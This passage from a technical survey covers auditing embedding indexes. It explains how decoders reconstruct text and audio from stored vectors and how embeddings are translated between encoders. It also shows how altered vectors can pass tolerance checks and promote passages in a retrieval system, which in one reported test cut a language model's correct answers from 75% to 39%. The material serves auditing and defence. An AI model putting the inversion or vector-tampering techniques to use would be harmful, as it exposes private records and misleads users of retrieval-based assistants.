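Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, need fewer pairs because they train the decoder entirely on vectors from an encoder of their own. They then fit a matrix W that maps the missing encoder's vectors into the space of that second encoder. If the rows of E_V are the stored vectors of the leaked texts, and the rows of E_A are the second encoder's vectors for the same texts, W minimises the squared error |E_V W − E_A|². The solution is

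W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

To reconstruct the source content of a new vector, the auditor multiplies the vector by W and runs the decoder on the result. The formula for W uses a matrix inverse that exists only if there are at least as many pairs as coordinates. With 1,000 pairs and 1,536-coordinate vectors, the auditor has to use the pseudo-inverse of E_V instead, which gives the smallest of the many matrices that fit the pairs equally well.

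With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN reached a Rouge-L of 0.41 on ada-002 vectors, compared with 0.07 when Chen and colleagues used random vectors. The decoder scored only 0.54 on vectors from its own encoder, so the alignment caused a fairly small part of the error. Thirty pairs were enough for a score above 0.20, while a single pair gave about 0.10, barely better than random vectors.

Scrambling the vectors provided little protection. In a separate test with another encoder, reordering the coordinates reduced the score from 0.43 to 0.35, and a linear transformation reduced it to 0.39. An auditor can undo most of such a change with pairs, but not with similarities alone.

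In the original paper, ALGEN needs the leaked texts to fit W, because the second encoder has to embed them, and no later step uses the missing encoder. Chen and colleagues ran the original encoders only to create text-vector pairs for their experiments, and an auditor with paired access already has such pairs. Raelijohn and colleagues contradict the paper on both points when they list ALGEN among the methods that query the encoder and describe its leaked vectors as coming without their texts.

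ALGEN recovers the general content of a text better than its details. On OpenAI vectors, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.34 for names of organisations and 0.14 for dates. When the decoder had trained on a different kind of text from the target, its Rouge-L score on ada-002 vectors was 0.19. An auditor whose pairs come from marketing copy can expect a similar drop on legal letters.

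### Music from audio vectors

Decoders trained on pairs also work for sound. In *How Much Audio Is Left in an Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) adapted Stable Audio Open, a text-to-audio model, to take vectors instead of written prompts. They trained a separate decoder for each type of vector, using pairs of vectors and five-second clips without vocals from about 220,000 music tracks. Once the pairs exist, this method doesn't need the encoder either.

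To test whether a reconstruction resembled its own source more than other music, the researchers ranked all 26,367 test clips by similarity to the reconstruction. They also counted how many of ten descriptive tags a music-tagging model assigned to both the source and the reconstruction.

| Vectors used | Correct clip ranked first | Correct clip in top ten | Tags in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP, one vector per clip | 0.6% | 3.4% | 75% |
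| ConvNeXt, averaged over frequencies | 9.4% | 20.1% | 80% |
| ConvNeXt, frequencies kept separate | 35.2% | 53.9% | 81% |
| EnCodec, 750 vectors per clip | 89.4% | 91.3% | 85% |

CLAP, with a single vector per clip, is the closest to an ordinary embedding index. Its 0.6% is about 150 times chance, so the vectors contain information about the particular clip, but almost every reconstruction was closer to another clip than to its own source. The 75% tag overlap suggests that the decoder usually produced the right kind of music, but this figure is hard to interpret because the study gives no tag overlap for unrelated clips.

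Glytsos and McFee warn that a generative decoder fills in whatever the vector leaves ambiguous with typical audio, so a convincing drum pattern may reflect the decoder's training data and not the source. They also warn that a poor reconstruction may be the decoder's fault. For example, when EnCodec's own decoder reconstructed clips from EnCodec vectors, the correct clip always ranked first, but with the adapted decoder it ranked first 89.4% of the time.

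### Controls for invented detail

Text decoders also invent details. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the source described a 59-year-old man with cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The decoder trained only on leaked pairs described a 64-year-old man with a faulty heart valve. The output is fluent and plausible, and the patient's sex is correct, so someone without the source note could not tell that the age and diagnosis were wrong.

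An auditor should keep some vectors with known source text out of training and reconstruct that text first. As with probes, all documents from one client or template should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the decoder may reproduce a letter from its training data that differs from the held-out one only in the name.

As the next control, the auditor shuffles the held-out vectors and compares each reconstruction with the wrong source item. Suppose 50 of 1,000 held-out notes concern diabetes. Diabetes appears in the reconstructions of 30 of these notes and 95 others, so 30 of the 125 mentions (24%) are correct. After shuffling, only about 6 of the 125 would be correct by chance. The vectors clearly carry information about diabetes, but any single mention of it in a reconstruction is still probably wrong.

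A prior-only baseline shows what the decoder produces without any information from the vectors. The auditor trains the same decoder on the same texts but gives it the same vector every time. If the decoder still mentions diabetes in a tenth of its outputs, or keeps producing the same account number, the auditor has reason to distrust those details in the real reconstructions.

Chen and colleagues' random vectors are a useful but easier baseline to beat, since a decoder may produce unusually poor text from a vector unlike any it has trained on. Each index also needs its own controls, because in their results random vectors scored a Rouge-L of 0.07 on one text collection and 0.12 on another. A score of 0.10 would therefore beat the baseline on the first collection but not on the second.

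### What a reconstruction shows about undisclosed content

A reconstruction is strong evidence of undisclosed content when it contains a detail that the decoder was unlikely to produce by itself. For example, if it pairs an unusual name with a date of birth, and a patient register from outside the training data lists the same pair, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A common diagnosis is much weaker evidence, and the auditor should report it with the decoder's error rate for that diagnosis on held-out items. Even a correct reconstruction shows only what the vector represents. If someone planted the vector, the stored source item may not contain the reconstructed content.

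A failed reconstruction proves much less than a successful one. On the GTR passages, vec2text's first guess was never exactly right, yet the full method recovered 92% of them from the same vectors. An auditor who had tried only the first step might have concluded that the vectors didn't preserve the wording. Even when a decoder gets nearly every word wrong, a probe may still detect from the vector that the text is medical.

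A decoder's failure to recover content is stronger evidence that the content is absent if the decoder has succeeded on comparable items. If it recovers the patient's name from 36 of 40 held-out letters but produces no names from 10,000 other vectors, then letters of that kind are probably rare among those vectors. If it recovers none of the 40, finding no names in the rest of the index tells us little about whether such letters are there. Failure to recover content missing from the training pairs is equally uninformative, because the decoder may never have learned to reproduce it.

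An auditor who has only the vectors can't train these decoders or measure their error rates on the index. The auditor would first have to translate the vectors into the embedding space of an encoder that still runs.

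## Translating an unknown index into a known embedding space

Translating the stored vectors into the space of a working encoder would let the auditor search the index with new queries again, compare its vectors with those of phrases such as "heart failure", and use inversion methods that check candidate texts by embedding them. Translation is fairly easy with a few thousand pairs. Without any pairs, it has worked very well in some published experiments and failed completely in others.

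### Fitting a map from pairs

An auditor with pairs starts by embedding the source items with an available encoder. Each item i then has a vector xᵢ from the missing encoder and a vector yᵢ from the available one. ALGEN fits an unrestricted linear map between two such sets. The orthogonal Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. It finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimises

Σ |Qxᵢ − yᵢ|²

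Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, describe the standard solution, which dates from 1966. The auditor computes the matrix M = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ and its singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with no negative entries. The best map is

Q = UVᵀ

Because Q doesn't change the length of any xᵢ, the error is smallest when Σ yᵢ·Qxᵢ is largest. That sum equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of UᵀQVS. Since UᵀQV is orthogonal, none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and they all equal 1 when Q = UVᵀ.

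Suppose the missing encoder gave an invoice the vector (1, 0) and a contract the vector (0, 1), which point at 0° and 90°. The available encoder gives them (0.17, 0.98) and (−0.98, −0.17), which point at 80° and 190°. The invoice's vector has to turn by 80° and the contract's by 100°, so no single rotation fits both. M has rows (0.17, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.17), and UVᵀ has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), a quarter-turn that leaves each vector 10° from its target. The same rotation turns a third stored vector, (0.6, 0.8), whose text the auditor doesn't have, into (−0.8, 0.6). The auditor can then look for known texts near that point.

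Maystre and colleagues also prove that a good rotation exists whenever the two encoders give similar dot products. If the dot products differ by δ (as a root mean square), the average squared distance between the translated vectors and their targets is at most √(2D) × δ, where D is the number of coordinates. For vectors of length 1 with 768 coordinates, this guarantees an average cosine similarity of at least 0.80 when δ is 0.01, but only about 0.02 when δ is 0.05. The encoders they tested did much better than the bound guarantees.

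Maystre and colleagues tried every combination of seven text encoders on three collections, using 10,000 documents to fit each map. Searching one encoder's vectors with another's queries failed almost completely without a map but became workable with one. On two of the three collections, a stronger query encoder could substantially improve the results from an old index. These findings are more encouraging than those from Zhao and colleagues' tests of adapters. Adding pairs beyond about 10,000 made little difference. The method normally requires both encoders to return the same number of coordinates, so when the numbers differed, they padded the shorter vectors with zeros. An auditor can also use the transpose Qᵀ to map new queries into the index's space.

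The results in *Drift-Adapter* may depend partly on its choice of encoders. On its text collections, queries from the new encoder reached 59–72% of the target recall without a map, which is hard to reconcile with the near-total failure Maystre and colleagues saw. If the two encoders were unusually compatible, the headline 95–99% won't carry over to less similar ones. When the old vectors came from GloVe, a much simpler method that averages word vectors, the best adapter reached only 71.5%.

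### The strong Platonic representation hypothesis

An auditor without paired embeddings has two sets of vectors that represent different texts. Similarities between vectors alone don't determine what any direction means, so the auditor has to assume that the missing encoder arranged its texts much as other encoders do.

Huh and colleagues proposed a broad version of this assumption in 2024. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Jha and colleagues rely on a stronger version. They conjecture that networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge on a shared space, even if their architectures and training sets differ, and that one can learn to translate between their representations without matched examples.

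The evidence for the broad version is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the original tests used only 1,024 samples, with one caption per image. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that an image model and a text model align much less closely than two image models or two text models do. This matters less to an auditor translating between two text encoders.

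Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models share structure but reject the Platonic explanation that the models have discovered a fundamental level of reality. The similarity might come from the embedding algorithms, or from the fact that all the training data describe life on Earth as humans experience it. Translation could work whichever explanation is right, so an auditor doesn't have to settle this.

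Balestriero and LeCun prove in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) that two joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a family of encoders, learn the same representation up to a rotation if their training examples relate the same underlying states of the world. Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues explain in *DuoJEPA* (2026) that paired samples are enough to identify this rotation, but the means and covariances of unpaired samples aren't. A method without pairs therefore needs more detailed information about the samples, such as the positions of clusters.

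### How vec2vec learns a translation

Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, trains a set of small neural networks on vectors from the unknown encoder and vectors from a known one. An input adapter for each space (A₁ or A₂) converts its vectors into a shared latent space of intermediate vectors. A shared network T processes them, and an output adapter (B₁ or B₂) converts the result into a vector in either space. The translations in the two directions are

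F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))) and F₂(y) = B₁(T(A₂(y)))

The first of the four training objectives is adversarial. Discriminator networks learn to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that they classify as real. Similar adversarial training in the latent space makes the two encoders' intermediate vectors harder to tell apart.

A translator can fool the discriminators and still misplace the texts. Suppose each space has one cluster of legal texts and one of medical texts, equally large and similar in shape. A translator that swapped the two clusters would produce a realistic distribution of embeddings, but with every legal text where a medical text belongs and every medical text where a legal text belongs.

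The second objective, reconstruction, requires a vector mapped into the latent space and back to its own space to be nearly unchanged. The third, cycle consistency, requires the same of a vector translated into the other space and back, and penalises |F₂(F₁(x)) − x|². Both discourage the networks from discarding information, but neither rules out the swap, because swapping twice restores the original vectors.

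The fourth objective preserves pairwise similarities, so two texts that were close before translation should be equally close afterwards. With only two clusters the swap still passes, but with dozens of clusters at irregular distances very few wrong arrangements fit. (The formula in the paper, taken literally, compares the similarities of unrelated texts, so anyone rebuilding vec2vec should check the published code.)

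Jha and colleagues tested translation from an encoder called GTE to one called GTR with some of these parts removed. The full method matched 91% of texts correctly. Removing the similarity objective, cycle consistency or the latent contest reduced this to 0%.

### Where vec2vec works and where it fails

The main experiment used five text encoders, which gives 20 directions of translation. The researchers trained each translator on a million passages per encoder, with no passage shared between the two encoders. The passages came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. To test a translator, the researchers translated the vector of a new text and found the nearest of 8,192 real vectors from the target encoder. Top-1 accuracy is the share of texts for which the nearest vector was the target encoder's own vector for that text.

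Three of the encoders, GTE, E5 and Stella, have the same backbone, a language model called BERT. Their vectors were largely compatible before any translation, so it helps to separate them from the rest:

| Test texts | Different backbones, translated | Same backbone, translated | Same backbone, untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 8,192 candidates | 0.82–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
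| Tweets, 800 candidates | 0.53–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Medical records, 8,192 candidates | 0.01–0.60 | 0.46–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

Untranslated vectors scored 0.00 on all three collections when the encoders had different backbones, so the translation results on Natural Questions are impressive. When the encoders shared a backbone, translation was unnecessary and sometimes did harm. On medical records, translating GTE vectors into E5's space reduced accuracy from 0.98 to 0.54. An auditor should therefore search the untranslated index with each available encoder before trying anything more elaborate.

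Translators trained only on Natural Questions often did poorly on medical records. Seven of the 14 translations between different backbones scored 0.12 or less, and translation between GTR and E5 scored 0.01 in both directions. Rare vocabulary may be part of the reason. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that different models' representations are more alike for frequent words than for rare ones. If the same is true of whole texts, translation will do worst on unusual content, which is often what an auditor is looking for.

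An auditor shouldn't judge a translation by its average cosine similarity, because a translated vector can be close to the correct vector and just as close to thousands of wrong ones. When medical records embedded with GTR were translated into E5's space, their average similarity to the correct vectors was 0.82, yet only 1% matched. On Natural Questions, a simpler method reached 0.83 for the same two encoders but didn't get meaningfully more matches than chance.

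CLIP, which was trained on paired images and captions, gave mixed results even on plain text. Top-1 accuracy was 0.00 or 0.01 for translations in either direction between CLIP and GTE or E5, but ranged from 0.13 to 0.72 with the other three encoders. A difference in encoder size was less of a problem. Translations between GTE and a Qwen encoder with about 37 times as many parameters scored 0.92 and 0.88, although with only 1,024 candidates to choose from.

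The number of stored vectors also matters. Jha and colleagues reduced the number of GTE vectors available for training the GTE-to-GTR translator, while keeping a million from GTR:

| GTE vectors | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 50,000 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.85 |
| 500,000 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.92 |

This matches an auditor's position quite well, since the auditor can embed as many public texts as needed with the known encoder but can't enlarge the index. With 10,000 vectors, vec2vec would be nearly useless.

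The experiments were easier than an audit in one respect, because both encoders' training texts came from the same collection. An auditor who doesn't know what an index contains can't be sure to choose similar texts for the known encoder. For example, an index of engineering reports may have clusters that a sample of Wikipedia lacks. Jha and colleagues' tests on tweets and medical records don't address this problem, because the researchers switched to those texts only after training.

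### What translated vectors reveal

Even a translation that fails to match individual texts may preserve their subjects. To test this, Jha and colleagues embedded 2,673 disease descriptions with the known encoder and found the ten closest to each medical record's translated embedding. They counted a translation as successful if at least one of the ten applied to the patient.

Between encoders with different backbones, searches succeeded for 9–36% of records with translated vectors and 3–20% with untranslated ones. Translation usually helped, but it recovered much less than an oracle that embedded the records' original text with the known encoder, the same one used for the descriptions, which succeeded for 76–100%. Between encoders with the same backbone, translation made the results worse in all six cases.

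Accuracy at sorting tweets into 19 topics was 24–38% with translated vectors and 24–34% with the oracle. Jha and colleagues note that translation often beat the oracle, but this is weak evidence that translation preserves meaning well, because the oracle's accuracy never exceeded 34%.

They also tried to reconstruct 50 emails from Enron, a defunct energy company, by applying an existing inversion method to the translated vectors. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to judge whether each reconstruction leaked any information when compared with the original. For the best combination of encoders, it judged that 80% did. In one example, a notice that an expense report was ready for approval came back as "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec".

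That reconstruction has the right subject, but an auditor couldn't tell from it whose expenses they were. The 80% figure is based on only 50 emails, so its 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%, and choosing the best of many combinations biases it upward. Jha and colleagues report no test in which the judge compared reconstructions with the wrong emails. Office emails have a lot in common, so some of the judge's positive answers could be coincidences.

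### Choosing a training run without pairs

Adversarial training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues trained several versions of each translator from different random starting points and kept the best. To measure the instability, they trained 15 translators between encoders with the same backbone and 15 between encoders with different ones. In the first group, 14 reached a top-1 accuracy of at least 0.80 and the other reached 0.72. In the second, only three reached 0.80. (The paper labels both groups "e5→gte", which share a backbone, so it is unclear which encoders the second group used.)

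An auditor without pairs couldn't have picked out those three, because measuring top-1 accuracy requires knowing which vectors belong to the same text, and Jha and colleagues don't describe another way to choose. If each run has a 20% chance of success, the auditor needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of at least one good translator. Jha and colleagues limited each run in these tests to two days on a graphics processor. At that limit, 14 runs take four weeks of computing, and the auditor still has to identify a good translator among the results.

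A handful of pairs would solve this problem. If the auditor knows the text behind five stored vectors, they can embed those texts with the known encoder, mix them with about 8,000 others, and check whether each translated vector lands closest to its own text. Random matching would get at least one of the five right only about 0.06% of the time, so three correct matches would be convincing. The auditor can therefore use five pairs to choose between translators, although five are too few to fit a good one directly.

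Without pairs, it is risky for the auditor to choose the run that best meets its own training objective. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, tested a different method that matches image encoders with text encoders without pairs. It failed in 68 of 105 trials, and its objective could be high even when the matches were wrong.

Yin and colleagues propose checking whether other encoders produce the same matches. If two encoders match photograph 12 with caption 40, an unrelated pair of encoders should do the same. This check detected failures in their experiments, but it requires several encoders to have embedded the items on each side. An auditor has only one encoder's vectors for the index, and so can use neither this check nor their remedy, which pools the vectors of several encoders before matching and had no failures in 105 trials.

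An auditor could still compare repeated runs of vec2vec. Successful runs should assign similar texts to the same stored vector, while failed runs should mostly disagree. This check is reasonable but untested, and it would mislead the auditor if several runs made the same mistake.

### A simpler method: mini-vec2vec

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) aligns two embedding spaces without adversarial training. It assumes that the spaces differ by little more than a rotation and uses clusters to find that rotation. It first subtracts the average vector from each set and scales the resulting vectors to length 1. It then divides each set into 20 clusters and measures the similarity between each pair of cluster centres within the same space.

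The next step matches the clusters, much as the triangle in the earlier example matched three. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between centres i and j in the first space, and tᵢⱼ is the similarity in the second, the method looks for the matching π that maximises

Σ sᵢⱼ t_π(i)π(j)

where the sum runs over all i and j. Trying all the ways to match 20 clusters is impossible, so Dar uses an approximate search, repeats it 30 times and keeps the highest-scoring result. None of this requires pairs. Because clustering is partly random, the method repeats the whole process 30 times and combines the results.

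The method describes each vector by its similarities to all the matched centres, which makes vectors from different spaces comparable. For each vector in the first space, it finds the 50 vectors in the second with the most similar descriptions and averages them. This average stands in for the vector's missing counterpart, and the Procrustes method fits a first rotation to these artificial pairs.

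Dar then refines the rotation in two ways. The first refinement rotates a sample of 10,000 vectors into the second space, averages the 50 real vectors nearest to each, refits the rotation using these averages, and blends it equally with the previous one. Dar repeats this 50 to 100 times. The second refinement divides the first set into 500 clusters, rotates their centres, uses them as starting points for clustering the second set, and refits the rotation once more. Repeating the second refinement made the results slightly worse.

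With the same five encoders, mini-vec2vec reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 in all 20 directions. From E5 to GTR, vec2vec's weakest direction, mini-vec2vec scored 0.96 and vec2vec scored 0.82. Mini-vec2vec needed only about 26,000 vectors from each encoder and ran in under ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a GPU. Mini-vec2vec's accuracy barely changed across three runs.

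The exception was GTR and GTE, where the method often converged on a worse solution until Dar increased the number of clusters from 20 to 30. An auditor without pairs might not have noticed the problem, but the effect would have been modest, since the failed runs still matched about 90% of texts.

This makes mini-vec2vec the better first choice for text. However, Dar tested it only on Natural Questions, again with both sets of vectors from the same collection, so its accuracy on medical records or a private company's files is unknown. It may also do poorly on encoders that differ by more than a rotation. Gokmen and colleagues trained pairs of encoders on X-rays paired with their reports, and on optical images paired with radar images. When the training included a translation objective, a rotation explained most of the relation between the two spaces, but the relation was much weaker in a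 control without that objective.

### Would a planted signal survive?

None of these studies plants a signal in an index and then translates the index, so any answer is an inference from how the methods work.

A Procrustes map preserves all distances within the index, so a planted vector is as unusual after translation as before. Translation may also help the auditor explain it. If a vector stored with a notice about office hours lands among texts about wire transfers, the auditor has good reason to investigate.

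Translation would remove other changes. If someone had added the same vector to every item in the index, mini-vec2vec would remove it when subtracting the average. Scaling to length 1 would erase a message hidden in the vectors' lengths. If someone had rotated the whole index, the fitted map would reverse the rotation. One of the adapters in *Drift-Adapter* keeps only 64 directions, so it would delete any signal outside them.

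Vec2vec would probably remove some planted signals. Its adversarial objective rewards translations that look like ordinary vectors, so it would tend to make unusual vectors more like the rest. Cycle consistency counteracts this by requiring that the original vector be recoverable from its translation. But a few planted vectors in a million would have little effect on training, as with rare content in a sparse autoencoder. *Drift-Adapter* found that its failures were mostly on queries about rare entities or on the boundary between topics, and planted vectors may be similarly hard to translate.

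An auditor with the source texts might also try to check that each stored vector matches its text by translating the vector and comparing the result with the known encoder's vector for the same text. This would catch only large changes. On Natural Questions, the average cosine similarity between vec2vec's translations and the correct vectors ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, or angles of about 42 to 23 degrees. Search rankings can depend on differences of only a few degrees, so an alteration could change the rankings and still be much smaller than the normal translation error. The auditor should look for planted signals in the original vectors and use translation to find out what the suspicious vectors represent.

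## Detecting altered and planted vectors

Someone with write access to an index can change the vectors without changing any of the texts. An auditor who has the encoder can recompute the vectors and compare them, but the comparison has to tolerate differences that arise without tampering, and even a small tolerance can let a harmful change go undetected. Without the encoder, the auditor has to use much coarser checks.

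### Why recomputed vectors rarely match exactly

The rounding noise mentioned earlier occurs because the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. An encoder performs millions of additions, and their order differs between setups.

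Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that repeated runs in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, gave identical vectors, but changing the batch size (the number of texts processed together) changed them slightly. Another program, ONNX Runtime, gave the same full-precision vectors for every batch size on one x86 machine, but slightly different ones on an ARM processor. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) also reports that three encoders gave identical vectors across five runs in the same configuration, and that changing the numerical precision changed the vectors only slightly.

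*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a similar effect from hardware. Results changed when the researchers switched to a different model of graphics processor, but eleven days later a second machine with the new processor model reproduced every vector exactly. An auditor who knows the original hardware, software and batch size may therefore be able to demand an exact match, while one who doesn't needs to set a tolerance.

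Search results can change even when the vectors don't. In the same medical-document study, the default vector index in the search engine Elasticsearch gave different results for 3 of 33 queries after an identical rebuild. The study's own exact search returned the same results every time. An auditor who compares rankings should use exact search, or an ordinary rebuild may look like tampering.

### The margin law

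A typical check accepts a stored vector if its cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least a tolerance τ. It therefore accepts any vector within arccos τ of the recomputed one, where arccos τ is the angle whose cosine is τ. Even a tolerance of 0.99 allows a difference of up to 8.1 degrees.

Whether 8.1 degrees matters depends on how close the competition is in a search. For a query q, let θ_g be the angle between the query and the correct passage, and θ_c the angle between the query and the closest other passage. The difference is the angular margin:

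m(q) = θ_c − θ_g

A vector that passes the check can be at most arccos τ closer to the query than the honest vector was. If the margin is smaller than that, an altered vector for the competing passage could pass the check and still outrank the correct passage. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call the result the margin law:

exposed share of queries = share of queries with m(q) < arccos τ

Suppose the correct passage is 40 degrees from the query and its closest competitor is 45 degrees away. A tolerance of 0.99 allows a vector to move 8.1 degrees, so the check would accept a vector for the competitor that is 36.9 degrees from the query and outranks the correct passage. A tolerance of 0.999 allows only 2.6 degrees, which keeps the competitor at least 42.4 degrees away, so the correct passage still ranks first.

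Feretzakis and Papaspyridis calculated the exposed share for two encoders on SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages:

| Cosine tolerance | Angle allowed | Exposed queries, BGE-M3 | Exposed queries, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 91.9% |

The law's predictions matched simulated attacks exactly, as expected, because the law is simple geometry. It is useful because an auditor can calculate its result from genuine vectors and a log of past queries without altering anything. The result varies between collections and encoders, so no single tolerance is safe for every index.

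These percentages overstate the danger in some respects. They include every query that an attacker could affect individually, but one altered index wouldn't necessarily mislead all of them. They cover only questions whose correct passage ranks first in the unaltered index, which was 78% of the answerable ones with BGE-M3 and 70% with MiniLM. They also apply only to an attacker who knows the exact wording of the query. When the attacker knew only other questions about the same passage, the exposed share at a tolerance of 0.99 fell to 21.7% and 10.2%.

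Some exposed queries are harmless because the competing passage has the same text as the correct one. This was true for 18 of the 23 BGE-M3 queries exposed in ArguAna, a collection of arguments, at a tolerance set to ordinary rounding noise.

However, the law assumes that the attacker alters only the competitor's vector. An attacker who could also move the correct passage's vector away from the query could overcome a margin twice as large. At a tolerance of 0.999, that would expose just under half of the BGE-M3 queries, since their median margin was 5.2 degrees.

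An auditor may need a much wider tolerance if the owner ran the encoder at 8-bit precision. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that accepting 99.9% of honest 8-bit vectors from MiniLM required a tolerance of 25.3 degrees, which left 98–100% of queries exposed. In a test with 100 questions on a small offline device, altered vectors within that tolerance reduced a language model's correct answers from 75% to 39%. With a tolerance of 2.6 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.999), the model still answered 74% correctly, because the planted passage was off topic and needed a larger change to get into the results. A strict tolerance therefore limits which passages an attacker can promote, even if it can't stop closely ranked passages from switching order.

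### Compressed indexes

Compression makes the problem worse, because a decoded vector differs from the original even if nobody has tampered with it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance for each storage format at the largest angle they saw in untampered data, so that the check raised no false alarms. Across five collections and two encoders, these tolerances left 2–15% of queries exposed with 8-bit scalar quantisation, 55–89% with 4-bit, and about 100% with product or binary quantisation.

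They confirmed this on a product-quantised index of 57,638 financial documents, built with the open-source search library FAISS. For each of 60 queries, they altered the stored codes of one irrelevant document. All 60 altered vectors passed the check, and the altered document ranked first for 25% of the queries (95% interval 16–37%).

The experiment's 25% is well below the law's 100%, but the two figures measure different things. The law's figure measures whether any competing passage could win with the most favourable vector that the check would accept. In the experiment, the attack had to promote one particular document, which normally ranked between 11th and 60th, using only entries in the codebook. The method was also simple, so 25% is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

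### Comparing codes instead of angles

For compressed indexes, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose that the auditor embed the text again, compress the new vector with the index's codebook or rounding levels, and check that each stored code matches the new one.

Comparing codes can catch a change that a cosine similarity check misses. Suppose the 16 levels of a 4-bit code run from 0 at −4 to 15 at 4. The codes for the kitten vector (1, 2, 2) are then 9, 11 and 11. If the index contains 10, 11 and 11 instead, these decode to (1.33, 1.87, 1.87), which is 7.3 degrees from the original. The cosine similarity is 0.992, so a check with a threshold of 0.99 would accept the altered vector. A comparison of codes would reject it because the first code is wrong.

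Rounding noise matters only near a boundary between two levels. The boundary between levels 9 and 10 is at about 1.067. If the recomputed coordinate is within a few ten-millionths of it, an honest build on another computer could have stored either code. The auditor therefore accepts both, then replaces the stored code with the one they computed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this replacement canonicalisation, and it prevents whoever built the index from gaining anything by choosing between the codes. Even without it, the exposed share was at most 0.16% with properly calibrated boundaries.

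This check works best on the formats that did worst under the tolerance check. When two different processors computed the same vectors, 91–99% of the 8-bit codes matched exactly, compared with at least 99.995% of the product-quantised codes, because wider cells absorb more rounding noise. With an allowance for ambiguous codes, the check accepted every honest vector on all three platforms tested. It also caught all 60 altered vectors in the FAISS index.

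An auditor who recomputes every vector and replaces the whole index without comparing the old vectors to the new ones would repair any tampering but not detect it.

The codebook must come from someone other than the party under suspicion. The method also doesn't check the links between vectors that many databases add to speed up search, because the texts alone don't determine those links. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis work for a company that sells software in this area and funded the study, but they have released their code and data.

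An auditor without the encoder can't recompute the vectors, but may be able to use half of this method. If the owner kept a trusted copy of the uncompressed vectors, the auditor can compress that copy and compare the resulting codes with those in the index. This would reveal changes made during or after compression, but would not show whether the uncompressed vectors were correct.

### Checking texts with a second encoder

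An auditor with paired access can embed the retained texts with any encoder that still runs, then compare each text's ten nearest neighbours in the index with its ten nearest under that encoder. The earlier test of candidate encoders used the average overlap, but here the auditor checks each text separately. A text whose two lists share no neighbours may have the wrong vector. This method of finding tampering is inferred from research with other aims, so its error rates are unknown.

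Even without tampering, different encoders often return different neighbours. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) compared the search results of 19 encoders. The Jaccard similarity between two encoders' top-ten lists was mostly below 0.5, meaning the lists shared fewer than seven documents. Between a Mistral encoder and an OpenAI encoder on a collection of COVID-19 research, it was 0.18, or about three shared documents. The overlap was even lower on larger collections.

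Three neighbours in common is far more than chance would produce. In an index of 100,000 texts, the ten nearest neighbours of a randomly placed vector would include, on average, only about 0.001 texts from the correct list. But some genuine vectors will also have no neighbours in common with their correct lists. If this happened to 2% of them, the auditor would have to sort through 2,000 false alarms, perhaps to find a handful of altered vectors.

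Encoders agree more about a text's single nearest neighbour than about its wider neighbourhood. *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a Jaccard similarity of about 0.7–0.8 for the nearest neighbour and 0.37–0.45 for the nearest 50. All the encoders had learned by contrastive training, which pulls related items together and pushes unrelated ones apart. Short distances in one encoder's space correlated strongly with those in another's, but long distances hardly correlated. Comparing only the nearest neighbour would still flag 20–30% of texts with genuine vectors, so the auditor couldn't rely on it alone.

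The same study suggests a better test, which describes each vector by its distances to a few anchors (nearby items whose vectors in both spaces are known). Suppose a text's stored vector has distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 to three anchors, and its new vector has distances of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.9. The second set is 1.5 times the first, so the two vectors are consistent. If the stored distances were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the vectors would be inconsistent because the ratios would differ.

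The researchers repeated this with many small groups of anchors and turned confident matches into new anchors. Starting from only 15 known pairs, they recovered over 90% of the matches between Mistral and OpenAI vectors on a financial collection. An auditor could start from 15 pairs they have good reason to trust and check whether the method links each remaining stored vector to its supposed text. Nobody has measured how well this would expose tampering, and legitimate vectors that the method failed to match would again cause false alarms.

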